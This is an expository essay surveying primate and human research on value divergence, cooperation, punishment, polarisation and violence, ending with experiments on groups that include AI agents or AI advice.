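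A social network has fewer connections when three well-connected males are missing, even if nobody else changes, so Flack and colleagues compared the removal days with ordinary days from which they had deleted the males' data. When the males were really absent, the remaining monkeys had fewer grooming and play partners, though the number they sat in contact with hardly changed. Fewer of them were linked through a shared partner than their number of direct partners would predict, and they mixed more with monkeys who had a similar number of partners. They also formed tighter cliques in the network of who stayed near whom, but cliquishness didn't increase significantly in the other three networks.

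Earlier work on the same group found that when the males were gone, aggression rose and there was less friendly contact, including reconciliation after fights. No other monkey took over their role. Removing a low-ranking female didn't have the same effects, so losing a companion for the day doesn't explain the results.

Flack and colleagues suggest that the remaining monkeys became more cautious about whom they interacted with, because a fight could spread more easily through a large network once nobody would stop it. If so, policing not only prevents injuries but also lets animals with different interests risk interacting with each other.

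The males could police because of their rank. A macaque acknowledges another's power by silently baring its teeth, and these three received far more of these signals than the rest. This arrangement is less secure than the bees' because the peace depended on a few powerful individuals who happened to intervene impartially. The experiment shows what happened without them, but not what would have happened if they had started to take sides. It also involved only one captive group, whose members couldn't leave.

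Some divergence might be an advantage if groups do better with a mix of temperaments. Much of the best-known evidence for this came from social spiders. Several influential studies reported that a colony's success depended on its mix of personalities, such as bold and shy. Journals have since retracted those studies because of problems with the data, so they don't support the idea, though older reviews may still cite them.

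### Two chimpanzee communities that split

Chimpanzees live in communities whose members spend the day in small parties that separate and meet again. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* cites genetic evidence that communities split permanently only about once every 500 years. Researchers have seen two such splits, and killings followed both.

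The first was at Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall's team watched a community divide in the early 1970s. *The timing and causes of a unique chimpanzee community fission* (Feldblum, Manfredi and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the split from field notes. The researchers mapped ties among 19 males between 1967 and 1972, counting two males as friends if they arrived together at Goodall's feeding station more often than other pairs (Duke University, *How Infighting Turns Toxic for Chimpanzees*, 2018). At first the males mixed freely. In 1971 northern and southern cliques began to harden, and by 1972 the males socialised almost entirely within their own clique. Between 1974 and 1978, northern males killed about half a dozen former companions.

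The split came during a power struggle between a new alpha male, Humphrey, and two southern rivals, Charlie and Hugh, when the ratio of males to females was unusually high. Feldblum and colleagues found that the chimpanzees had been one community with the beginnings of subgroups, not two communities brought together by Goodall's bananas, as some researchers had suspected. The bananas may still have affected how the chimpanzees got along.

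Researchers have kept records on the chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, since 1995. Nobody fed the animals, and the community grew to about 200 members, in a western and a central cluster with very loose boundaries. ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence* reports that about 29% of individuals switched clusters from one year to the next. Of the infants born between 2004 and 2014, 44% had parents from different clusters.

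On 24 June 2015, a party of western chimpanzees heard central chimpanzees nearby, went quiet and ran away, and the central party chased them. Aaron Sandel, who was there, says in Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* that nobody had seen anything like it before. The two clusters then avoided each other for six weeks. The last infant with parents from both sides had been conceived that March. By 2017 the centre of the old territory had become a border, and by 2018 there were two groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the west and 107 in the centre.

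*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Western group made 24 attacks over the next seven years, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 adolescent and adult males from the Central group disappeared without having seemed ill, and the Western group may have killed some of them too. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) puts the rate of killing at about 3.4% of the Central group a year, more than 30 times the median for chimpanzee communities. The Western group was smaller but made all the attacks that researchers observed, perhaps because its core males had been close for years.

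There is little sign that a difference in values caused any of this. The chimpanzees had no religions or ideologies to divide them, and as far as anyone can tell, the males on both sides wanted the same things, namely food, mates and rank. They resemble Bob and Sally, who have identical priorities and want the same house. At Ngogo, the friendships that had linked the clusters changed. Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014, and some of the males may have served as bridges between the two sides. A new alpha male took over in 2015. In January 2017, a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees, including some of the last with ties to both clusters.

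Sandel and colleagues argue that the breakdown of such ties can be enough to polarise a community and lead to killing. The primatologist Michael Wilson, who wasn't involved, told Mongabay that this leaves open what caused the ties to shift, and suggested competition over food or territory. Sandel suspects food wasn't short, but the team is still investigating. Researchers can't test how the decade would have gone if the males who died had lived. They also can't tell whether the chimpanzees came to want different things before they parted or only afterwards, when each group had its own territory to defend.

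This community had killed outsiders before and had benefited from it. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Ngogo chimpanzees, then still united, killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. In 2009 they expanded their territory by 22%, moving into land where many of the victims had lived. Births rose from 15 in the three years before the expansion to 37 in the three years after, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%.

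That is a before-and-after comparison of one community, so something else may have contributed, although Wood and colleagues found no increase in the share of trees bearing fruit. If they are right, a group that can destroy its neighbours at little risk gains land and keeps it. The repeated games described earlier don't allow for this. The males at Ngogo had cooperated for two decades while killing outsiders, and when the community split, former companions became outsiders.

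The extra land may have helped cause the split. Sandel suspects that the community's unusual size was one of the strains on it, and it could hardly have grown so large without those births, though nobody has shown that the community would otherwise have stayed together.

Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, also live in distinct groups and can be aggressive. But the primatologist James Brooks told Live Science (*Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*) that bonobo groups form tolerant, cooperative associations with each other and don't fight lethal conflicts like the chimpanzees'.

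## Human populations: how far people's values differ and when difference goes with violence

People, unlike chimpanzees, can say what they want, so researchers don't have to infer human values from who fights whom. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, analysed interviews with 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. They had tested many possible questions beforehand and kept the 12 that best predicted people's choices in experiments with real money.

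Two of their measures resemble quantities in the formal models. To measure altruism, interviewers asked people how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate and how willing they were to give to good causes. The answers roughly indicate how much weight people put on others' welfare. To measure negative reciprocity, interviewers asked people how willing they were to take revenge for very unjust treatment, even if it left them worse off, and to punish anyone who treated them or others unfairly. Deterrence in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on that willingness.

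### Most of the variation is between neighbours

For each of the six traits in the survey, about four in five pairs of countries had averages too far apart to be due to chance. But people within a country differed from each other far more than countries did, as the table shows.

| Trait | Variation between countries | Variation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
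| Positive reciprocity (returning favours) | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 93.0% |

These are shares of variance, which is measured in squared distances. Taking square roots, two random people from the same country are typically 93% to 96% as far apart on any of these traits as two random people from anywhere in the survey. Moving to another country therefore adds little to the differences you already live with at home. (Trust is partly a belief about how others will behave, so it fits the definition of a value less well than the rest.)

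The table probably exaggerates the differences among people in the same country. Careless answers add to the variation within a country but largely cancel out in an average of a thousand people. If half of the measured variation in altruism were noise of this kind, differences between countries would account for about 25% of the real variation instead of 12%, and the other three-quarters would still be within countries.

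Results for broader values are similar. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, compared three data sets that each measured values differently: one of students and teachers in 67 countries, one of representative samples in 19 European countries, and one of representative samples in 62 countries. They found that countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most, and they rejected strong claims that culture determines values. In a separate data set of 144,857 workers, language group accounted for 7% to 17% of the variation in personal values and 3% to 12% of the variation in personality, which few people think culture determines. The difference between the two ranges was not significant.

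Ethnic groups within a country differ even less. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, used survey data from 76 countries on people's norms, values and attitudes. They measured how much of the disagreement in a country disappears when you look only inside its ethnic groups:

overlap = (total disagreement − average disagreement within groups) / total disagreement

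where disagreement is the chance that two random people give different answers. Overlap is 0 if ethnicity reveals nothing about a person's answers and 1 if it reveals everything. According to the economists' own summary, *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), the average was 0.012, so 98.8% of the variation in culture was within ethnic groups.

An example with two equal groups and a yes-or-no question about whether children should be obedient shows how small that is. If two-thirds of one group and one-third of the other answered yes, the overlap would be 0.11, about nine times the real average of 0.012. At 0.012, 55.5% of one group and 44.5% of the other would answer yes, so nearly half of the people who share your answer would belong to the other group.

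The average covers many questions, so it could hide a few on which two groups are completely opposed. General surveys of values also don't include questions about who should own a particular valley or whose language the courts should use. On such questions, two groups could, like Bob and Sally, have the same priorities but make incompatible demands.

### The violent few

Averages are also a poor guide to rare individuals, and every large society includes some people who care very little about others. Psychologists use the term psychopathy for a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse, shallow emotions, deceitfulness and behaviour that breaks social or legal norms. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, such people may put almost no weight on anyone else's points.

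Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies with 11,497 participants and estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy, with a margin of error from 1.6% to 7.9%. Individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. In studies that used the standard clinical assessment, a checklist that draws on an interview, the estimate was 1.2%. The estimate was 1.9% in samples of the general community and 12.9% among people recruited through organisations, such as managers and advertising staff, although the last figure comes from only three studies with 668 people.

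Much of this spread comes from researchers using different cut-offs. The evidence generally favours treating psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* highlights the dependence on definitions and measurements in its subtitle. Three of the 15 studies counted anyone as psychopathic who scored more than two standard deviations above the norm on a questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, that rule picks out about 2% of the population used to set the norm, however psychopathic its members are overall.

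Even at 1.2%, the lowest of the combined estimates, a workplace of 100 people has about a 70% chance of including somebody who meets the definition, so most people regularly deal with such a person. Many people who meet the definition never commit a crime. Among North American prisoners, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women met the clinical threshold, which is far more than in the general population but still a small minority.

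Violence is more concentrated than psychopathy. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions* (Örjan Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) covers all 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 who still lived there at 15. Between 1973 and 2004, 3.9% of them were convicted of at least one violent crime, which included assault, robbery and threats but not sexual offences. The 24,342 people with three or more convictions made up 1.0% of the population and accounted for 63.2% of the convictions. About one person in 850 had at least 11 convictions, and this group accounted for 20% of the total.

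Convictions for violence averaged about 0.1 per person. If each conviction had gone to a person chosen at random, only about 350 people would have had three or more, far fewer than actually did.

The most violent people aren't simply those with the worst values, though. Someone who is violent when drunk, for example, may regret every fight. About 35% of people with three or more convictions had received a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, compared with 1.6% of people of the same age and sex without a conviction. About 10% had a diagnosed personality disorder, compared with 0.4%.

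### What contains the violent few

Sweden remained one of the world's more peaceful countries throughout, so a society can stay relatively peaceful even when 1% of its people are persistently violent. It is less clear whether this is because police and courts restrain those people or because one person can do only limited damage.

Punishment failed to deter many of them. Of those with one violent conviction, 44% were later convicted of another violent crime, as were 59% of those with two convictions and 68% of those with three. Örjan Falk and colleagues calculated that if every violent career had ended at the third conviction, 53% of all the convictions would not have happened. They also note that the effect of California's "three strikes" law, which imposed very long sentences on repeat offenders, is hard to establish.

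These findings don't show that enforcement has little effect. The register doesn't record how long people spent in prison, so some of those with one or two convictions may have been locked up before they could get a third. We also can't tell from it how many of the other 96% would have turned to violence if nobody had punished it. Flack and colleagues could study that kind of question in macaques by removing the three males who broke up fights, but the Swedish data contain no such comparison. The data also count only convictions, so they miss any crime that nobody reported or solved.

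The limit on individual damage is easier to see. The 24,342 persistent offenders averaged about six violent convictions each over as much as three decades. If 1% of a population each seriously injured one person a year, at most 1% of people would be injured each year, which is terrible but survivable for the society. If each could injure 100 people a year, they could injure everyone. The share of hostile people a society can survive therefore falls in proportion as the harm each can do rises, and this would become an acute problem if individuals ever got the means of mass destruction.

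Sweden is a mild example. According to *Understanding medical aspects of violent crimes in Sweden's region Skåne*, homicides rose from 68 in 2012 to 116 in 2022, entirely because of shootings linked to criminal gangs. Firearms killed 63 people in 2022, so the other 53 homicides were fewer than the total a decade earlier. Some other kinds of killing, including those involving alcohol, had declined. The rise could have happened without much change in Swedes' values, since guns and organisation can make the same few people more dangerous.

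### Many small groups or two large ones

Gangs are small, and civil wars need many more people who are willing to fight on the same side. For a long time, researchers looked for the source of such wars in ethnic diversity, which they usually measured by fractionalisation (the chance that two random people belong to different groups). The economists Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, used an index with a different shape:

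polarisation = 4 × [p₁²(1 − p₁) + p₂²(1 − p₂) + … + p_G²(1 − p_G)]

where each p is a group's share of the population and G is the number of groups. If you pick three people at random, the sum in brackets is the chance that the first two belong to the same group and the third doesn't. Multiplying by 4 makes the highest possible score 1.

| Groups | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
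| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Three equal groups | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |

When a country has only two groups, its polarisation is exactly twice its fractionalisation, so the two measures rank such countries identically. The rankings can differ when countries have three or more groups. On the polarisation index, a country with ten equal groups is no more at risk than one with a 90% majority.

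*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) found that, once income per person was taken into account, countries with more ethnic or religious diversity had been no more likely to experience significant civil violence. Fearon and Laitin attributed the risk instead to conditions that favour insurgency, including poverty, political instability and rough terrain. Poor states tend to have weak armies and police, so on this account a state's ability to enforce order matters more than how mixed its population is. They also found that the number of civil wars had grown mainly because long conflicts had accumulated since the 1950s and 1960s, not because the end of the Cold War had released ethnic hatreds.

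Montalvo and Reynal-Querol replied, in effect, that earlier researchers had used the wrong measure. They divided 1960 to 1999 into five-year periods and found that polarisation was a significant predictor of whether a country had a civil war. This held when they included other measures of diversity and when they used other data. The risk of civil war was greatest where a country was split between two equally strong groups.

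That result is disputed. A country at war in one period is likely to be at war in the next, so treating each period as independent evidence can make a pattern look stronger than it is. A later reanalysis that allowed for this found no support for the link with polarisation. The link could also arise if polarisation makes wars longer but no more likely to begin, since a longer war appears in more periods. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2007), in *Ethnic Polarization and the Duration of Civil Wars*, found that wars lasted longer in polarised countries.

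National figures can also mislead because groups aren't spread evenly across a country. If a country has ten groups of equal size, with two living in each of its five regions, its national polarisation is only 0.36, but polarisation within every region is 1. *Ethnic diversity and conflict* argues that this pattern is common, since minorities in very diverse countries tend to be concentrated in particular regions. Conflict in such countries is more likely to stay within a limited area, so the country may survive fighting that destroys coexistence in one province.

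In 2012 the economists Joan Esteban, Laura Mayoral and Debraj Ray objected that nobody had given a good reason to expect fractionalisation to capture ethnic divisions. In their theory, the right measure depends on what the groups are fighting over. If the winners gain something they can all enjoy at once, such as an official religion, large groups have the most to fight for and polarisation predicts conflict. If the winners gain something they must divide, such as oil money, each member of a small group gets more of it, and fractionalisation predicts conflict better. They found evidence for both links.

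Their index of polarisation also includes the distance between groups, which they estimated from differences between languages. The simpler formulas count only the sizes of the groups, so a country divided between two equal groups scores 1 whether the groups want opposite things or nearly the same thing. A null result from either simpler formula is therefore weak evidence that differences in values are harmless.

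### When values line up with identity

Desmet and colleagues could test values more directly because they had data on both people's ethnicity and their survey answers. They considered three possible sources of hostility. People might dislike anyone who disagrees with them, anyone from another ethnic group, or only members of other ethnic groups who also disagree with them.

The first two had little support. Ethnic diversity had no effect on civil conflict by itself, and cultural diversity was, if anything, associated with less conflict. The two kinds of diversity were unrelated across countries. Germany and South Korea are fairly uniform in ethnicity but diverse in values, while Pakistan has many ethnic and language groups whose members give similar answers.

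Conflict was more likely where the two coincided. Desmet and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in overlap went with a 17% increase in the probability of civil conflict. If that increase is proportional, a country with a 10% risk would go to 11.7%. They call the effect large, but most of the risk has other causes. Countries with more overlap also tended to be poorer and to provide fewer public goods.

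This is the most useful of the cross-country findings for judging how much divergence a society can tolerate, because the total amount of disagreement seems to matter less than how it is distributed across groups. Suppose a population is split equally between two ethnic groups, and half of the population favours strict upbringing. If opinion is unrelated to ethnicity, each person has as many allies in the other group as in their own, and a campaign against that group would also target half of the people who agree with them. If opinion follows ethnicity exactly, nobody has allies in the other group, although the total amount of disagreement is the same. At Ngogo, too, killing began after the chimpanzees lost the ties that had linked the two clusters.

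However, conflict could cause overlap as well as result from it, because war drives groups into separate towns and schools, where their values may drift apart. Overlap is lowest in Latin America and the rich democracies and highest in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and these regions differ in many other ways that affect the risk of war. The average overlap is also only 0.012, so survey errors could easily distort the differences between countries.

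The content of people's values may matter as well as their arrangement. In the Global Preference Survey, countries whose people reported more negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish unfair treatment, had more armed conflicts. The correlation was 0.37, so negative reciprocity can account for about 13% of the variation between countries. When Armin Falk and colleagues added it to geographic and climatic factors, it explained a further 7 percentage points of the variation.

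This correlation doesn't establish that vengefulness leads to war, because years of war may make people vengeful. If vengefulness does lead to war, that complicates the case for punishment as a substitute for shared values. The measure combines a taste for revenge with a readiness to punish people who treat others unfairly, and the second keeps cheats in check. A population with neither trait would have no way to enforce its norms, but too much of them may turn misunderstandings into feuds. Sharing a high regard for revenge could therefore make two countries more likely to fight.

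### Tipping points in politics

When opinions on unrelated subjects begin to line up with party loyalty, political parties can divide people the way ethnicity does. Some researchers think this process has tipping points, beyond which a society no longer returns to its earlier state after a shock. If they are right, a country could look stable for years and then become divided without any large change in what its citizens want.

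In a hypothetical town of 100 people, ten always refuse to cooperate with the other party, and 40 never refuse. The remaining 50 cooperate unless at least 30 people are refusing. Normally only the ten refuse, and the town gets along.

If a scandal leads 15 of the 50 to refuse for a month, 25 people in total are refusing. The others keep cooperating, and the town recovers when the month ends. If the scandal leads 25 of the 50 to refuse, the total is 35, which is enough for the rest of the 50 to join in. All 60 then keep refusing even after everyone has forgotten the scandal, because each of the 50 still sees far more than 30 people refusing.

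Reversing the damage takes more than undoing the original shock. Persuading 25 people to cooperate again would leave 35 refusing, so the 25 would soon give up. A mediator would have to win over 31 people at the same time to bring the number refusing below 30. The scandal changes only the townspeople's expectations about each other, not their values. The town meets the definition of stable coexistence for shocks of up to 19 people and fails it at 20.

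Michael Macy and colleagues published a more elaborate model in 2021 that behaves similarly. They simulated people whose opinions shift towards those of their allies and away from those of their opponents, then exposed them to a shared threat, such as a pandemic or a foreign attack. The threat brought people together when polarisation was low, but not once it had passed a critical level. Beyond that level, reducing the hostility that had caused the division did not reliably reverse the division. The critical level was hard to recognise until the population had passed it.

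Stefan Thurner, Markus Hofer and Jan Korbel proposed in 2025 that a population can split into hostile camps because people have more close friends. In their account, somebody with five close friends is more willing to drop one over a disagreement than somebody with only two, and the population splits abruptly once social networks become dense enough. In surveys from Europe and the United States, they found that the average number of close friends had risen from about two to about four since 2000, and that polarisation had increased sharply around 2008 to 2010.

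This is surprising, because you might expect more friendships to connect the camps. But the evidence is that two trends moved at about the same time, in a period that also included a financial crisis and the spread of smartphones and social media. A sharp rise in division doesn't prove there was a tipping point either. To identify one, researchers would need to see the division remain after the pressure eased, which hasn't yet been possible in most countries. A divided electorate also doesn't necessarily become violent, since people who refuse to befriend their opponents may still accept losing an election to them.

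## Experiments with people: how many free riders a group can carry

Experimenters can change one feature of a small group and keep the rest the same. This brings them closer to learning how a divided society would have fared with fewer uncooperative members, which we can't learn from election results and conflict records. They often use the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players.

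In a common version, four players each get 20 tokens and decide in private how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Payoff to each giver | Payoff to each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | none present |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
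| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | none present | 20 |

A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but 0.4 to the player who contributed it. Whatever the others do, a player therefore earns 12 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. If everyone is selfish, each player ends up with 20 tokens, although they could all have had 32 by contributing everything.

With one free rider, the three givers still get 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would have if nobody gave. With two free riders, the remaining givers get only 16 each, less than if nobody gave. So in terms of payoffs, this group can carry one free rider but not two. Whether it actually carries one depends on how the givers react to somebody who earns 44 tokens at their expense.

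Suppose again that players value each other's points at some fraction of their own. A player who gives a token loses 0.6 points and the other three gain 1.2 in total, so giving is worthwhile if the fraction exceeds a half. A player above a half would give everything, even to a group of free riders, and a player below a half would never give anything, but most people do neither.

### Most people match what others give

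In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants how much they would give at each possible level of average giving by the other players. The answers could determine real payments, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. A third were free riders, who gave nothing however much the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more.

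Later experiments have mostly confirmed this. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) classified 55% of people as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) found 73% conditional cooperators and 12% free riders in the control group of a German experiment in April 2026. Some of the variation probably comes from researchers defining the types differently.

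If 23% of a population are free riders, a random group of four has a 65% chance of including at least one, so most such groups have to cope with free riding.

*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler game, played outside the laboratory by more than 50,000 people in nationally representative samples from 125 countries. Each participant could take more money, or accept less and trigger a donation to a climate charity if a stranger from the same country also accepted less. Overall, 69% cooperated, and national rates ranged from 28% to 92%. More cooperative countries tended to be richer and more peaceful. However, the benefit went to the climate and not to the other player, so someone who doubted the charity might have refused to cooperate but still been a good neighbour.

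SAFE's *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026) found that participants expected, on average, only 47% of their fellow citizens to cooperate. This pessimism matters because conditional cooperators give little when they expect little from others. Learning that others shared their concern made people modestly more willing to cooperate.

### Why contributions fall

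When the same people play repeatedly, contributions usually decline. Suppose three of the four players each give the average of what the other three gave in the previous round, while the fourth never gives anything. If the three start by giving 12 tokens each, each sees the others give 12, 12 and 0, and so gives 8 in the next round. They then give 5.3, 3.6, and by the seventh round about 1.

By this arithmetic, a single free rider would eventually bring contributions to zero in a group of any size, though in a group of 100 the others would still be giving about 11 tokens in the tenth round. One player who gives a substantial amount regardless of what others do can stop the decline. If one of the three matchers always gave 20 instead, the other two would settle at 10 tokens each, because the average of 20, 10 and 0 is 10. But Thöni and Volk found that such people are very rare.

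Contributions can also collapse without any free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline mainly to people who are willing to match others but prefer to give somewhat less. If four players each give 80% of what the others gave on average in the previous round, their contributions fall from 12 tokens each to 1.6 by the tenth round. All four have the same fairly cooperative values, yet they end up giving almost as little as four egoists would. Closely matched values therefore don't guarantee cooperation, and removing the free riders might not preserve it.

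Matching what others contribute can also help a group. Drawing on an experiment in 34 countries, *The private solution trap in collective action problems* (2026) identifies early contributions and conditional cooperation as two ways groups everywhere solved a shared problem.

### What punishment changes

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing what everyone had contributed. Players punished free riders heavily, even when they gained nothing material by it, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose to high levels when punishment was possible and fell towards zero when it was not.

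In the same researchers' *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), players changed groups every round and never met the same person twice. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. A free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, so the others have to spend more than 4 tokens between them to make free riding unprofitable. Any of them can leave this expense to the rest, which makes punishment itself a public good. Players still paid to punish, apparently out of anger, although only strangers in later groups would benefit if the free rider started contributing.

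People will also choose to join a group with sanctions once they have seen the alternative. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let players choose before every round between a group where members could punish or reward each other and one where they could not, a design that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reuses with AI agents. Most people initially avoided the group with sanctions, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing almost the maximum. Newcomers arrived gradually, and it is easier for a group to maintain a norm its members already enforce than to establish one among people who all arrive together.

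Punishment doesn't help everywhere, though. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 16 groups of university students around the world. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* explains that the students were all middle- or upper-class, to make the groups comparable. In some places students punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, which economists call antisocial punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the cities where students quickly learned to profit from cooperation. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many paid to punish people who had been more generous than they were, even though they had benefited from that generosity.

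Revenge is one possible motive, since a free rider who has lost tokens may guess that a generous player was responsible. Whatever the motive, punishing contributors undermines deterrence. If free riders lose 15 tokens to punishment and contributors lose none, contributing is more profitable, because free riding gains only 12. If contributors lose 5, the difference in losses shrinks to 10 and free riding is more profitable again, even though the group now spends more on punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment in some of the cities was strong enough to cancel the benefit of having punishment.

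It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, though we can't tell from this which came first. Enforcement therefore can't fully replace shared values, because it works only if people roughly agree on who deserves punishment, as Hadfield and colleagues argued about law.

### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

Free riders profit from a rule that others keep, while other dissenters will accept losses to replace it. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues measured how many dissenters of the second kind a convention can withstand.

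Researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up between 15% and 35% of each group and always used a different name.

In the five groups where confederates were below 25%, an average of 6% of the other members used the new name at the end. In the five groups at 25% or above, most members adopted it. One group where the new name failed to spread had just one fewer confederate than a group where it succeeded.

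A minority can change which name a group uses because people judge what is normal from a few recent encounters. Suppose you remember your last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group use the new name, the chance that at least seven of your 12 partners used it is about 1 in 1,500. At 25% it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes others more likely to encounter the new name, so at 25% people can switch to it faster than they switch back.

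Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. Their model predicts a higher threshold when people have longer memories, and other researchers have proposed thresholds from 10% to 40%. The figure also doesn't measure how many free riders a group can carry, because players in this game had nothing at stake except matching. People who care about a convention may resist change longer, and may also keep a convention that harms them. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a laboratory experiment in which people's preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm, and many groups kept a harmful one because the penalty for deviating alone was too high.

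### Groups that include AI

Most experiments of this kind use all-human groups. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, instead put three people in each group with a simple computer program. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program either gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players had 100 tokens per round for ten rounds and saw only the group's total contribution.

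The label had no detectable effect on how much the 236 participants contributed. Average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 in every condition. An equivalence test put the effect of the label at less than 5 tokens, but it treated participants as independent even though members of a group influence each other.

More surprisingly, the program's behaviour didn't make a clear difference either. Pure matchers would have cut their contributions by a third each round alongside a free rider, but these people responded only weakly to what others gave and tended to repeat their previous choice. So these groups kept up a moderate level of cooperation for ten rounds with one free rider in four. They might have reacted more strongly if they could have seen who was giving nothing.

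People may be less generous when machines are in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 experiment by Makovi and others, in which people who believed all their partners were machines cooperated less. Punishment alone didn't close that gap, but punishment combined with rewards did.

Suspicion of AI can reduce cooperation between humans too. Atella-Suri and Kube forbade some participants to use AI and varied whether the other members of their group might be using it for advice. These participants gave an average of 9.5 of their 20 tokens when nobody could use AI, and 7.4, or 22% less, when others might be using it. The shares of free riders and conditional cooperators hardly changed, but people thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate, and felt less close to them. Their suspicion had some basis, since ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving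 nothing 95 of the 100 times the researchers asked it for advice on the game. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

People in these two experiments faced a scripted program or only the possibility of AI advice. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people interacted with language-model agents. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds. In each round, random pairs described the same abstract shape, and they earned more the more similar their descriptions were. The researchers varied the number of AI agents from none to 18.

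With three agents, agreement was 8% higher than in an all-human group, and the agents mostly moved towards the humans' way of describing the shape. With eight agents, agreement was 23% lower than in the all-human group, and with 12 it was 14.5% lower. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but the group described the shape the agents' way. It listed triangles and squares, whereas people in the group with three agents had settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit. The six humans in the group with 18 agents were less satisfied with the description they ended up using.

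Each proportion of agents was tested on only one group, so chance could explain some of this pattern. The low agreement with eight agents is more credible, because it recurred in two further groups whose agents had different instructions. However, eight agents running a weaker model did not disrupt agreement in this way. Everyone in this game wanted the same outcome, but the agents began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. This was enough to disrupt agreement at one proportion of agents and to determine what the group agreed on at another.

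### From a short game to a society

The stakes in these games are tiny. Giving all 20 tokens cost a participant in the German experiment €1.20, and giving everything cost Mutzner and colleagues' participants about 4 pence a round. With so little at stake, people may be more generous or less careful about protecting themselves. We can't tell from these games how they would treat a rival for their land.

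The games seem to measure something lasting about people. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports that cooperation was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the global study, people's choices also correlated with behaviour such as donating blood. Experiments can also isolate the effect of a rule. If contributions rise when players can punish each other and fall when they can't, differences in values can't explain the change, because the researchers assigned the rules.

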